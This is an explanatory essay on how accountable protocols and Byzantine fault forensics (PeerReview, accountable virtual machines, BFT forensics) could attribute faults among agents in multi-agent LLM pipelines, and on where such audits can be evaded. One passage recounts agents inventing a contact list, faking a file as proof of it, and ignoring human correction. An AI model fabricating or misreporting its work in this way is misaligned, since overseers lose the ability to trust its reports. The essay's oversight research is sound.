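# Attributing faults to individual agents in multi-agent AI pipelines: what accountable protocols from Byzantine fault tolerance can and cannot do

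## What do accountable protocols and chains of AI agents have in common?

An accountable protocol is a set of rules for a network of computers, designed so that a computer that breaks the rules leaves proof that outsiders can check. Researchers designed such protocols for systems that span several owners who may not trust one another, such as the routing of traffic between internet providers. Software developers now also build chains of AI agents, in which several language models divide up a job and each passes its result to the next. When the final result is wrong, somebody has to work out which model to repair or replace, and perhaps which owner is responsible. In both kinds of system, participants exchange messages, something can go wrong along the way, and nobody can simply trust the participants' own accounts of what happened. Research on accountable protocols has produced exact definitions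 and proofs, so it is natural to ask how much of it applies to chains of AI agents.

### Nodes and Byzantine faults

The participants in a distributed protocol are nodes, usually computers, which influence one another by sending messages. Each node runs a program that specifies what it should send, given what it has received. A node is correct until it departs from its program, after which it is faulty. Some faulty nodes stop. Others keep running but send wrong messages, or send contradictory messages to different neighbours.

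*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) described this nastier case through a story about generals of the Byzantine army camped around a city. The generals must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine fault now means arbitrary faulty behaviour, malicious or not. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) lists software errors as well as attacks among the causes.

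The smallest version of the Byzantine generals problem has a commander and two lieutenants. The commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell who the traitor is. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with unsigned messages, no procedure works for three generals if one is a traitor, and that tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

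Nodes can instead sign their messages with a digital signature, a short piece of data computed from the message and a secret key. Lamport and colleagues require that no faulty node can produce a correct node's signature and that anyone can check whether a signature is genuine. The second lieutenant can then no longer invent a "retreat" order. If he does produce one with the commander's signature on it, the two orders together prove that the commander signed both, which no loyal commander would do. Signing two incompatible statements is called equivocation.

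### Masking a fault or detecting it

Byzantine fault tolerance (BFT) masks faults. Several nodes run the same program on the same requests, and the user accepts an answer only when enough nodes agree on it. Castro and Liskov explain why tolerating up to f faulty nodes takes at least 3f + 1 nodes in total, or four nodes for one fault and seven for two. With n nodes, the system must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f of them, because the f faulty ones may stay silent. But the silent nodes may be correct ones on slow connections, and then up to f of the n − f answers come from faulty nodes. That leaves at least n − 2f answers from correct nodes, and these are sure to outnumber the faulty ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

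The number of nodes needed to tolerate f faulty ones depends on the setting. In a note on the 1980 paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport puts the requirement at 2f + 1 if the nodes can sign their messages. Castro and Liskov's protocol needs 3f + 1 even though its nodes sign their messages, because the network may delay messages for an unknown time and the other nodes then cannot tell a slow node from a silent one.

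Masking a fault protects the user but doesn't necessarily reveal which node was bad. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) proposes letting the fault happen and catching the node responsible. The system should be complete, meaning that whenever a correct node observes the effects of faulty behaviour, evidence eventually emerges against at least one faulty node. It should also be accurate, meaning that no valid evidence ever emerges against a correct node. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a full system that the same group built on this plan.

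Detecting faults takes fewer nodes and messages than tolerating them. Detection needs only f + 1 nodes to handle f faulty ones, since one correct node is enough to audit the rest, and it still works when most of the network is faulty. According to a technical-report version of Haeberlen and colleagues' paper, guarding against a single fault through detection takes 6 messages per request, compared with 29 for Castro and Liskov's protocol. But detection happens only after the fault, so it can't help if a node has already deleted every copy of an important document. It also relies only on messages, so if a storage node reports that its disk is full, no other node can check the claim without looking at the disk.

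### Signed records

Catching a node after the event requires a record that the node cannot change undetected. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text of any length. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on the whole log. If somebody alters the third entry, every fingerprint from the third onwards stops matching.

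An editor with full access could recalculate all the fingerprints, so nodes in Haeberlen and colleagues' design must regularly give other nodes signed copies of their latest fingerprint. The other nodes keep these copies, which will not match a rewritten log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls a record tamper-evident if later changes, deletions or gaps are detectable. Tamper-evidence does not stop anyone from editing a log, and it does not make the entries true, since a node can put a valid signature on a false entry.

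### Pipelines of agents

An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and often some tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. A pipeline is a set of agents that pass work to one another to produce one result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one from 2025, in which a lead agent plans the research, subagents search in parallel, and another agent adds citations to the finished text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found from talks with industry that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, though some customer-facing systems passed work through a series of specialised stages.

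Finance has several clear cases. Anthropic publishes a reference agent called Earnings Reviewer. According to *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), it uses company filings to update a financial model, then drafts a note for a human to sign off. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a research prototype with six agents, including one that loads filings, one that calculates and one that writes the answer.

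A simplified pipeline of this kind will serve as the running example. A retriever finds a company's filing, an analyst computes revenue growth from it, a writer drafts a note for investors, and a checker approves the note. Revenue rose from 80 million to 92 million. That is a rise of 12 million on 80 million, or 15%. The note that goes out says 12%. At least four histories could lie behind it:

1. The analyst took the rise of 12 million for a percentage.
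2. The retriever fetched the wrong filing, say that of a subsidiary whose revenue rose from 50 to 56 million. The analyst correctly computed 12% from it.
3. The analyst sent 15%, and the writer altered the figure to 12%.
4. The writer altered the figure, and afterwards somebody edited the log so that the analyst's message reads 12% as well.

The checker missed the error in all four cases. Someone who reads only the note cannot tell the cases apart, and even with an unprotected log, they cannot tell whether the analyst made a mistake or someone edited the log.

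Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a pipeline that retrieves, extracts, calculates and writes up figures from US company filings. The models rarely miscopied a number. In 67.5% to 81.8% of the failed claims, depending on the model, the model copied or calculated correctly but attached the result to the wrong company, period, unit or accounting concept. When asked how many shares of one company the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra gave the holding of a single member firm, 256, instead of the group's 2,854,645. Such mistakes can go undetected. *FinVerify* (2026) notes that a calculation on revenue from the wrong reporting period can run without any error and still give a wrong answer.

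The checker's lapse is realistic too. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer on company filings, using gpt-4o-mini, now an old model, and planted 346 false figures after the first stage. A separate model acting as auditor flagged 72.0% of them at that point and 50.9% in the final text, where 82 of the 346 escaped both the auditor and a program that compared figures with the reference answers. The reviewer in this chain had no source documents, so it could only check whether the text was consistent with itself, and a smooth paragraph written around a wrong number passes that check.

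Newer designs add stricter checks, but each check can detect errors only in what it compares. FinVeriQA includes a validator to confirm that every number in the answer appears among the computed results. Applied to the revenue note, it would catch the writer's alteration. It would miss the analyst's slip and the wrong filing, because in both cases the analyst did compute 12%.

### Failure, fault and cause

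In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary for this in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. Here, the failure is the publication of the 12% figure. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. The analyst's wrong figure was an error as soon as it existed, but there would have been no failure if the checker had caught it. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The word "adjudged" is apt because somebody has to decide what the cause was.

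Protocol research uses "fault" more narrowly, to mean a participant's departure from its specification. This sense is more useful here because it separates breaking a rule from causing a loss. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a system can comply with its specification and still fail because the specification was inadequate. Agents often fail this way, and an agent that gives a wrong answer without breaking any stated rule has made an honest error rather than committed a fault.

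"Which model caused it?" therefore combines three questions: who wrote what, who broke a rule, and whose act changed the outcome. In the revenue note, these questions have different answers, as follows.

| History | Who first wrote 12% | Who broke a stated rule | Whose act made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise taken for a percentage | Analyst | Analyst, if its instructions state the formula | Analyst |
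| Wrong filing | Analyst, correctly from the figures supplied | Retriever, if its instructions named the parent company | Retriever |
| Figure altered | Writer | Writer, if told to copy figures unchanged | Writer |
| Figure altered, log edited | Writer, though the log names the analyst | Writer, on the same condition, and whoever edited the log | Writer |

The checker also belongs in the table, though its place is less obvious. Suppose its instructions told it to recompute every figure from the filing supplied, and it skipped this step each time. It then broke a rule in all four histories. Where the analyst slipped or the writer altered the figure, recomputing would have given 15%, and the checker would have stopped the note. Where the retriever had supplied the subsidiary's filing, recomputing would have confirmed the 12%, so skipping the step made no difference. Du and Chen (2026) separate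 breach from causation for this reason in *Audita*, a proposed audit system for groups of machines and agents. They also observe that ordinary debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came, or whether any are missing.

Even a complete log would not show which agent's action caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, because one agent may introduce a mistake, another may act reasonably on it, and a third may merely reveal it. It notes that the best early automated method identified the responsible agent in only 53.5% of recorded failures.

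Sometimes no single act is decisive. Reid and colleagues recount a case from mid-2025 in which OpenAI's o3, working with three other agents to organise an event, invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the four spent four days searching for it while humans told them it was not there. The wasted time resulted from o3's invention, Sonnet's file and the agents' failure to accept correction.

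Accountable protocols deal with the first two questions. Signatures establish who wrote what. To find out whether a node broke a rule, an auditor feeds the logged inputs to a trusted copy of the node's program and compares the outputs. A mismatch proves that the node broke a rule, because the nodes are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same outputs. Anthropic found that its agents took different paths from one run to the next even with identical prompts, so a mismatch between two runs of an agent may not indicate a fault. As for whose act made the difference, Haeberlen and colleagues' detector stops once it has evidence against a faulty node, and their definitions don't cover whether that node's fault caused a particular loss.

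## How does an accountable protocol prove that a participant misbehaved?

Haeberlen and colleagues explain PeerReview through an imaginary design called FullReview, in which every message passes through one relay that all the nodes trust. The relay would show each message to every node in the same order. Every node would keep a record of what every other node had sent and received, and anybody could compare that record with the rules. FullReview would catch any node that sent a wrong message and would never convict a correct one. But the internet has no such relay, few systems come with a formal specification of each node, and the work would grow at least with the square of the number of nodes.

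PeerReview does not use the relay. Each node keeps a full copy of only its own log, which a small set of other nodes, called its witnesses, audit. The witnesses use a trusted copy of the node's program, called the reference implementation, instead of a formal specification.

### What a node signs

Entry number k in a log has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k (such as SEND or RECV, for "receive") and a content c_k. The node computes a hash for it:

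h_k = H(h_{k−1} || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

H is the hash function, and || joins pieces of text end to end. Including h_{k−1} makes the log a hash chain. The formula includes only a hash of the content, so a witness can check the chain without holding the content itself. PeerReview's software uses this to save bandwidth. When a node sends its log to a witness, it replaces its own outputs with their hashes, because the witness will recompute those outputs anyway.

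The node then signs the pair (s_k, h_k). Haeberlen and colleagues call the signed pair an authenticator, and it took up 156 bytes with the cryptography of 2007. Anyone who holds it can prove tampering if the node later fails to produce a log that leads to the signed hash.

The sender and receiver exchange such commitments with every message. Say the analyst in the revenue-note pipeline sends its growth figure to the writer. The analyst first logs a SEND entry containing the recipient and the message. It then sends the message with the previous hash, the sequence number and its signature. The writer uses these to calculate h_k and check that the signature covers this message. If the signature is invalid, the writer discards the message. Otherwise it logs a RECV entry and returns an acknowledgement containing its own previous hash, sequence number and signature.

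Each side now holds the other's signature on a log that includes the message, so the writer cannot later deny that it received the 15% figure. It also cannot invent a message from the analyst, because a RECV entry is valid only with a matching authenticator from the sender.

### What the witnesses check

A dishonest node might keep two logs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another, and records each loan in a separate log. Each log looks fine by itself, and neither client can tell that the server has promised 13 units when it has only 10.

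To catch a node that keeps two logs, other nodes forward the authenticators they receive from it to its witnesses. From time to time, each witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks the node for all the log entries in between. A node with a single log can always supply them, and the resulting hash chain matches every other authenticator in that range. But if the node has kept two logs, the chain will have a different hash from at least one authenticator at the same sequence number. The node signed both hashes, so the mismatch proves that it misbehaved.

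A client could protect the server by withholding the authenticators. When witnesses audit a node's log, they therefore also extract the authenticators that the node received from others and forward them to those other nodes' witnesses. This step produces most of the extra messages as the witness sets grow, because every witness of one node may have to message every witness of another.

A witness next checks the node's conduct. It fetches the log entries added since its last audit and replays them on the reference implementation, starting from a snapshot of the node's state stored in the log. If the outputs differ from the logged ones, that stretch of log, the snapshot and the node's signature together prove that the node misbehaved. Any other node can repeat the replay and get the same result, without having to trust the witness.

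A node may also withhold its log or never acknowledge a message. Since a silent node may only be slow, PeerReview challenges it to respond. If the node withholds log entries, the challenge consists of two of its own authenticators, which show anyone that the entries between them must exist. If it ignores a message, the challenge is the message itself. The witnesses forward the challenge to the node and treat it as suspect until it responds. In the meantime, other nodes can refuse to deal with it. A correct node can always clear itself, since it either has the entries or can accept the message now.

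Finally, to spread the evidence, each node regularly collects the outstanding challenges and proofs from the witnesses of the nodes it deals with and checks them itself. All correct nodes therefore eventually agree on which nodes are faulty.

### Exposed and suspected

PeerReview thus has two grades of accusation. A node *exposes* another when it holds a proof of misbehaviour, and *suspects* another while a valid challenge to that node is unanswered. Suspicion ends when the node gives a valid answer, but exposure is permanent because other nodes can check the proof even after the old log entries have been deleted to save space.

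The guarantees apply to two kinds of misbehaviour, which Haeberlen and colleagues define formally in the technical report. A node is detectably faulty if it sends a message that affects a correct node, directly or through a chain of later messages, and the history behind that message either violates the node's program or contradicts the history behind another of its messages that affected a correct node. A node is detectably ignorant if it never acknowledges some message from a correct node, without being detectably faulty. With these terms, completeness and accuracy take an exact form:

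- **Completeness.** Every correct node eventually suspects each detectably ignorant node, and goes on suspecting it forever. If a node is detectably faulty, every correct node eventually exposes or forever suspects either that node or one of its faulty accomplices.
- **Accuracy.** No correct node ever exposes another correct node, or suspects one forever.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, since the network may delay messages for an unknown time.

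The clause about accomplices limits what an audit can show about where a fault began. An accomplice is a node that the bad message affected, directly or indirectly. Suppose node C breaks the rules in a message to B, B then sends a proper message to A, and only A is a correct node. A has B's signature and can request B's log. If B hands over its full log, C's signed message is in it, and C's own witnesses can then investigate C. If B hides C's message, A may never learn about C. But to hide it, B must withhold log entries or present a false log, so A ends up suspecting or exposing B.

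The proof in the technical report traces such a chain backwards. Each node that cooperates reveals the signed message it received from the node before it, and the trace ends at the original culprit or at the first faulty node that refuses. PeerReview can therefore guarantee that at least one faulty node is held responsible for each detectable fault, but that node may not be the one that started it.

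### The six assumptions

The proofs rest on six assumptions:

1. Each node's program is deterministic.
2. A message from one correct node to another arrives eventually, if the sender repeats it often enough.
3. The hash function is secure, which also means that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a text that produces it.
4. Each node has a signing key tied to a unique identity, and faulty nodes cannot forge a correct node's signature.
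5. Each node has access to a reference implementation of every other node's program, which can save its state as a snapshot and restart from one.
6. For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

If the sixth assumption fails, so that a node and its witnesses are all faulty, the node may escape detection. Completeness is lost, but correct nodes remain safe from exposure. A failure of the first assumption, determinism, is worse because it can lead to a correct node being accused. The proof of accuracy relies on a correct node logging its inputs faithfully and running a deterministic program, so that a replay must give the outputs in its log. Without determinism, a correct node can fail the replay, and the witness will hold what looks like valid proof against it.

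Haeberlen and colleagues encountered a mild form of this. Some of the programs they tested had timing bugs that appeared in the original run or in the replay, but seldom in both, and PeerReview flagged the mismatches. The researchers count this as a bonus because the evidence helped programmers reproduce bugs that are hard to find.

Ordinary software must usually be adapted to satisfy the first assumption. If a program reads the clock, the node must log each reading so that the replay can use the same times. If it draws pseudo-random numbers, the snapshot must include their seed. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to do this without making future numbers predictable. For a file server, Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel, partly because the file system sometimes used the current process's ID as a random number.

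### How many witnesses are enough?

More witnesses make it more likely that at least one is correct, but each witness has to redo the node's work. If at most a fraction φ of a network's N nodes are faulty, being certain that at least one witness is correct requires φN witnesses per node. For a network of 1,000 nodes with up to 10% faulty, that is 100 witnesses per node.

The number falls sharply if one accepts a small risk. Let each node have ψ witnesses, chosen at random. The chance that all the witnesses of a given node are faulty is φ^ψ. The chance that this happens to no node in the network is (1 − φ^ψ)^N. If P_f is the largest acceptable probability that some node has only faulty witnesses, then

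1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N ≤ P_f

and solving for the smallest whole number ψ gives

ψ = ⌈ ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^(1/N)) / ln φ ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take N = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and P_f = one in a million. Nine witnesses are all faulty with a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and across 1,000 nodes this adds up to about one in a million. So nine witnesses per node suffice. Eight would leave a risk ten times too high. A network of 10,000 nodes would need only ten.

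Witnesses can likewise send each other fewer messages. With nine witnesses on each side, an authenticator could take 81 routes from one witness set to the other, but one delivery between correct witnesses is enough. If the witnesses forward it along each route with a probability of about 19%, they send around 16 messages instead of 81, and the chance of missing a given forked log is only one in a million.

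The calculation multiplies the witnesses' chances of being faulty, which assumes they fail independently. If the same bug or intruder affects all nine at once, the real risk is close to the chance of that event, and adding a tenth witness hardly helps.

### What it costs

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST, and a streaming system whose users pass audio or video on to one another.

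| Application | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| File system | Average round trip of an empty request | Rose from 78 to 1,624 microseconds |
| File system | Requests handled per server, with 2 witnesses each | Fell to about one third |
| Email | Network traffic per node, with 5 witnesses each | Rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second |
| Email | Growth of each node's log | 14.4 MB per hour |
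| Streaming | Growth of each node's log | 147 MB per hour, including 135 MB of streamed content that a node could soon discard |

Signing and checking signatures accounted for nearly all of the delay in the file system. The delay, about 1.5 milliseconds per request, matters in an office network with many tiny requests but hardly matters over the internet. The servers lost capacity because each had to replay the work of two others as well as do its own, which left a third of its time for its users. In general, a node that audits ψ others keeps 1/(ψ + 1) of its capacity. When requests came in short bursts, the servers could postpone the audits until the load dropped and ran at almost full speed.

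Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that with the full guarantee, the email service could grow to about 130 nodes on the broadband connections of the time. With the two small risks set at one in a million each, the email service could grow past 10,000 nodes and the streaming system to at least 1,000.

In return, the systems could deal with misbehaving participants. In one test, three email nodes that stored all the full copies of an object claimed that it did not exist. PeerReview let other nodes expose them after their first false answer, and the service restored the object from its archive. Without PeerReview, the three nodes could have continued indefinitely. In another test, one of 100 clients in the streaming system took content without passing any on. The others exposed it and stopped sending it anything. Another client forwarded content only when its witnesses challenged it. It still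 received most of the stream on time, but it sent more data answering constant challenges than it would have sent by cooperating.

### The revenue note under PeerReview

In a hypothetical version of the revenue-note pipeline, the four agents are deterministic programs, each on its own machine with its own key, log and witnesses. The company's revenue rose by 15%, but the published note says 12%.

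Suppose the analyst received the right filing but mistook the rise of 12 million for a percentage. Its log shows 80 and 92 million as input and 12% as output. A witness runs the reference analyst on the same figures. If it returns 15%, the analyst's machine has departed from its program, and the witness can expose it. If the mistake is in the reference program itself, the reference analyst also returns 12%, and the analyst passes the audit. The second case is more likely for a deterministic program, because its mistakes usually come from its code.

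If the retriever fetched the subsidiary's filing, the audit clears the analyst, because the reference analyst also gets 12% from the same inputs of 50 and 56 million. Whether the audit exposes the retriever depends on what the database returned. If the database returned both companies' filings and the reference retriever picks the parent's, the witness exposes the retriever. If the database returned only the subsidiary's filing, the reference retriever passes it on just as the real one did, because a replay takes outside inputs such as the database's answer as given.

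A fault by the writer is the easiest to prove. Suppose the writer received 15% and wrote 12%. Its log contains both figures, the reference writer writes 15% when given the same input, and the analyst's signature on the original message confirms what the writer received.

In the fourth history, someone also edits a log to make it look as if the analyst sent 12%. If the writer edits its own log, it needs the analyst's signature on a message containing 12%, which it does not have, and its own acknowledgement commits it to a log containing 15%. If an intruder instead edits the log on the analyst's machine, that log no longer matches the authenticator sent with the analyst's message. The writer would benefit from discarding that authenticator, but its RECV entry is invalid without it, so the writer's witnesses find the authenticator and send it to the analyst's witnesses.

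Both the forgery and the writer's alteration are therefore detected, but the evidence of the edited log implicates the analyst. PeerReview treats a node and everything on its machine as one participant, so it cannot tell whether the analyst or an intruder edited the log. Someone would have to inspect the machine to find out.

The checker skipped its recomputation every time. When the filing was the right one, the reference checker rejects the note, so the witnesses expose the real checker for approving it. When the filing was the subsidiary's, the reference checker also approves the note. Skipping the recomputation then changed none of the checker's messages, so PeerReview cannot detect it.

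Where the analyst's machine departed from its program, then, the audit exposes both the analyst and the checker. It ranks neither above the other.

### Auditing a whole machine

PeerReview has to be built into each program, which requires access to the source code and a good understanding of it. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running any software unmodified inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. The virtual machine logs messages as PeerReview does. It also records events that the software itself does not determine, such as the exact moment a hardware signal interrupted it. An auditor who has the original software can then replay the entire machine.

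The machine's owner could tamper with the recorder, but this has limited use. Under the paper's definition, a machine is correct if the reference machine could have sent the same messages, given the same starting state and incoming messages. If it could not have, no recording, honest or forged, will make the replay succeed.

"Accountable Virtual Machines" tested replay audits on 26 cheats for Counterstrike, an online shooting game. The cheats were downloaded from the internet, and an audit could detect all of them. It would detect four of them however they were implemented, because they make a player do something impossible under the game's rules, such as firing more shots than the player has ammunition. The other 22 are detectable because the player has to install them inside the virtual machine. A cheater with enough skill could rebuild some of them outside it, for example as a device that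 feeds perfectly aimed mouse movements into the game. The replay would accept these movements as ordinary input.

The game ran at 137 frames per second instead of 158, and the compressed log grew by about 148 MB per hour. Auditing a game took about as long as playing it. An auditor can save time by replaying only parts of the log, but will miss any faults in the rest. An honest machine still always passes.

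The reference copy also defines what counts as correct, so if the original software has a bug, the bug recurs in the replay and the audit succeeds. The audit also succeeds if the owner uses such a bug to install other software.

### A definition that starts from the damage

These systems treat any visible departure from a participant's program as proof of misbehavior, whether or not it did harm. *Accountability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposed a more general definition for tasks such as voting, auctions and contract signing, where the usual concern is that a particular goal has failed, for example because the announced winner of an election did not get the most votes.

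In their framework, as *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) summarises it, a protocol comes with a set of accountability constraints. Each constraint specifies which participants may be blamed if a run has a certain property. A procedure called a judge examines the run and gives a verdict. The designers write a separate judge for each protocol.

*AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) develops a later version of the idea, in which a verdict is a logical formula built from statements of the form "A misbehaved", joined by "and" and "or". An example is "The analyst misbehaved, and so did the writer or the checker." A verdict is fair if it is true, so that it blames no honest participant. In the strongest form, individual accountability, the judge names specific participants, all of whom misbehaved. PeerReview provides this when it exposes a node. In a weaker form, the judge names a group and establishes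 only that somebody in it misbehaved. With an unprotected log, the reader of the faulty revenue note is unlikely to get even this weaker verdict.

When Küsters and colleagues applied their formal definition to existing protocols, they found unexpected weaknesses, and one protocol was unusable until they repaired it. According to *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting*, researchers have since used the framework to analyze several voting systems, including Helios and ThreeBallot.

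A fair verdict can still include participants whose misbehaviour had nothing to do with the failure. Suppose the analyst's machine departed from its program and produced the 12%, and the writer departed from its own program and misspelt the company's name. A verdict against both is fair because both misbehaved, and PeerReview would expose both, but the misspelling did not contribute to the wrong growth rate. *Programs as Actual Causes* notes that a judge in this framework should preferably give minimal verdicts, which leave out participants whose deviation was irrelevant to the violation. The framework does not determine who those participants are. It takes the accountability constraints as given and complete, so the designers must already know which deviations can cause which failure. *Programs as Actual Causes* suggests deriving the constraints from a definition of causation instead.

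## Whom can a consensus protocol convict after it has failed?

A consensus protocol lets n nodes agree on one value even if up to t of them are faulty. One way it can fail is that two correct nodes decide on different values, which can happen only if more than t nodes broke the rules. An investigator can often prove which nodes did by collecting their signed messages and counting the votes.

### Two quorums of three

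Suppose four nodes, A to D, must agree on a growth figure for the revenue note, and the protocol tolerates one faulty node, so n = 4 and t = 1. The protocol only has to produce agreement, so it has worked if all four decide on 12%, even though revenue rose by 15%. Each correct node signs one vote, and a node decides once it holds matching votes from a quorum of three.

Suppose A decides on 15% after votes from A, B and C, while D decides on 12% after votes from B, C and D. Any two groups of three drawn from four nodes share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 members. Here B and C belong to both groups, and each has signed votes for both figures. A correct node votes only once, so both are faulty, and anyone who can check signatures can confirm it. If only one node had been faulty, at least one of B and C would have been correct and would have refused to vote again, so the disagreement could not have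 arisen.

With n = 3t + 1 nodes and quorums of 2t + 1, any two quorums share at least 2(2t + 1) − (3t + 1) = t + 1 nodes. Unlike PeerReview, this method does not require replaying any node's program.

### Decisions in different views

The case is harder if the two decisions come at different times. A slow network or a faulty leader can prevent a decision, so most protocols proceed in numbered attempts, called views, each with its own leader. Nodes may vote again in a new view, so the protocol must stop them from contradicting an earlier decision.

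PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol, does this with locks. A node signs a final "commit" vote only after seeing that a quorum supports the value, and it then locks on that value. The leader of the next view must collect signed lock reports from a quorum. If any of these nodes has a lock, the leader must propose the most recently locked value.

Suppose A, B and C sign commit votes for 15% in view 1, and A decides on 15%. None of these messages reaches D. D leads view 2, and because A's report is delayed, it collects reports only from B, C and itself. B and C falsely report that they have no lock. D therefore proposes 12%. B, C and D vote for it, and D decides on it.

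Nobody has voted twice in the same view, but B and C signed commit votes that locked them on 15% and then signed reports denying the lock. An investigator identifies B and C by comparing the signers of the commit votes (A, B and C) with the signers of the reports (B, C and D). D signed no commit vote, and its report was true.

The investigator has to use the first view in which the nodes moved to a new value. The protocol allows A to change its lock once it sees that a quorum supported 12% in view 2. Comparing A's commit vote from view 1 with its report from view 3 would therefore make A look as guilty as B and C.

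Tendermint, a protocol used by many blockchains, does not use lock reports. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of Tendermint research, explains that the protocol punishes double votes within a round but not "amnesia", where a locked node later supports another value without the evidence that would justify the change. Signed votes alone do not prove amnesia, so an investigator would have to gather all the votes that correct nodes saw and match each one to its justification.

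### How many culprits, from how many records?

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rates protocols by three numbers, (m, k, d). If two correct nodes have decided differently and at most m nodes are faulty, the message records of k correct nodes are enough to prove that at least d nodes are guilty. The protocols below all tolerate t faulty nodes out of 3t + 1.

| Protocol | m | k | d |
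|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 2t | 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include the view number of their justification | 2t | 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include a hash of their justification | 2t | t + 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | t + 1 | 2t | 1 |
| PBFT with message authentication codes | t + 1 | 2t | 0 |
| Algorand | t + 1 | 2t | 0 |

In the last three rows, the investigator convicts at most one node, even though it has the records of every correct node and faces the fewest faulty nodes that can cause a disagreement.

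The three versions of HotStuff reach agreement equally well but differ in what each vote includes. A locked node may vote for a different value only if the leader shows it a certificate (a bundle of votes from a quorum) from a later view than its lock. If each vote includes the certificate's view number, the signed vote of a node that relied on an outdated certificate proves its guilt. If the vote includes only a hash, the investigator must also find the leader's message that matches it, which may require more records. If the vote includes neither, a guilty node can refuse to reveal what the leader sent, and nobody can show that its vote was unjustified.

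Even the best protocols in the table support convictions only when at most 2t nodes are faulty. With 2t + 1, the faulty nodes form a quorum by themselves and can produce certificates and show them only to some nodes. The investigator then cannot tell an improper change of vote from one that a hidden certificate justified. LibraBFT, the version of HotStuff developed for the cryptocurrency Diem, avoids this problem because its nodes cannot vote until they have the full blocks, including the certificates. With LibraBFT, an investigator can still convict t + 1 nodes when all but two are faulty.

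### One record, two histories

PBFT can authenticate votes with message authentication codes (MACs) instead of signatures. A MAC is a short tag computed with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The receiver can verify that a vote came from the sender, because no one else has the key. But it cannot prove this to a third party, because it could have made the tag itself.

Sheng and colleagues prove that this change makes conviction impossible. They construct two histories that leave the same record. With four nodes, the proof goes as follows.

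In the first history, A and B are faulty. C is the leader and honestly proposes 12%. B, C and D vote for it, and C and D decide on 12%. A receives none of these messages. A and B then fabricate a second set of messages in which C proposed 15% and A, B and C voted for it. Both tell the investigator that they decided on 15%.

In the second history, C and D are faulty. C proposes 15% to A and B, all three vote for it, and A and B decide on 15%. C and D then fabricate messages showing that C proposed 12% and that B, C and D voted for it. They tell the investigator that they decided on 12%.

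In both histories, the investigator receives votes for 15% by A, B and C from one pair of nodes, and votes for 12% by B, C and D from the other pair. An investigator who would convict A or B on this record in the first history would also convict them in the second, where they are innocent, and one who would convict C or D in the second would also convict them in the first, where they are innocent. The investigator therefore cannot safely convict anyone.

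The two quorums still overlap in B and C, but the overlap no longer proves anything, because C never voted for 15% in the first history and B never voted for 12% in the second. Signatures would rule out both histories, because A and B could not forge C's vote, and C and D could not forge B's.

But signatures don't always help. Algorand's nodes sign their messages, but its rules let a node switch to another value if too few votes reach it. Faulty nodes can make some of the others switch by withholding votes from them. Afterwards, each group reports that it heard nothing from the other. The record is the same whichever group was lying, and no message shows that somebody withheld a vote.

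### One culprit out of a majority

If every message is sure to arrive within a known time, a consensus protocol can tolerate t faults with 2t + 1 nodes. Sheng and colleagues prove that in any such protocol, an investigator can be sure of convicting only one node.

Suppose two of three nodes, A, B and C, are faulty. B deals with A as if C had crashed, and A decides on 15%. B also deals with C as if A had crashed, and C reports 12%. B signed messages in both conversations, so the investigator can convict it. A and C each report that the other was silent. One of them was helping B, but the record would be the same whichever it was, so the investigator can't convict either. Similarly, in a network of 101 nodes built to tolerate 50 faults, 51 nodes could be guilty and the investigator could convict only one.

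Many company databases use protocols such as Raft, which tolerate crashes but can be broken by a single lying node. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extends these protocols so that an auditor can always convict at least one node after a disagreement. It can't guarantee more than one conviction because a single node can cause a disagreement. In tests with small messages, the extended version of Raft reached 87.8% of the original's peak throughput and took 44 milliseconds longer to confirm a request.

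### Adding accountability to an existing protocol

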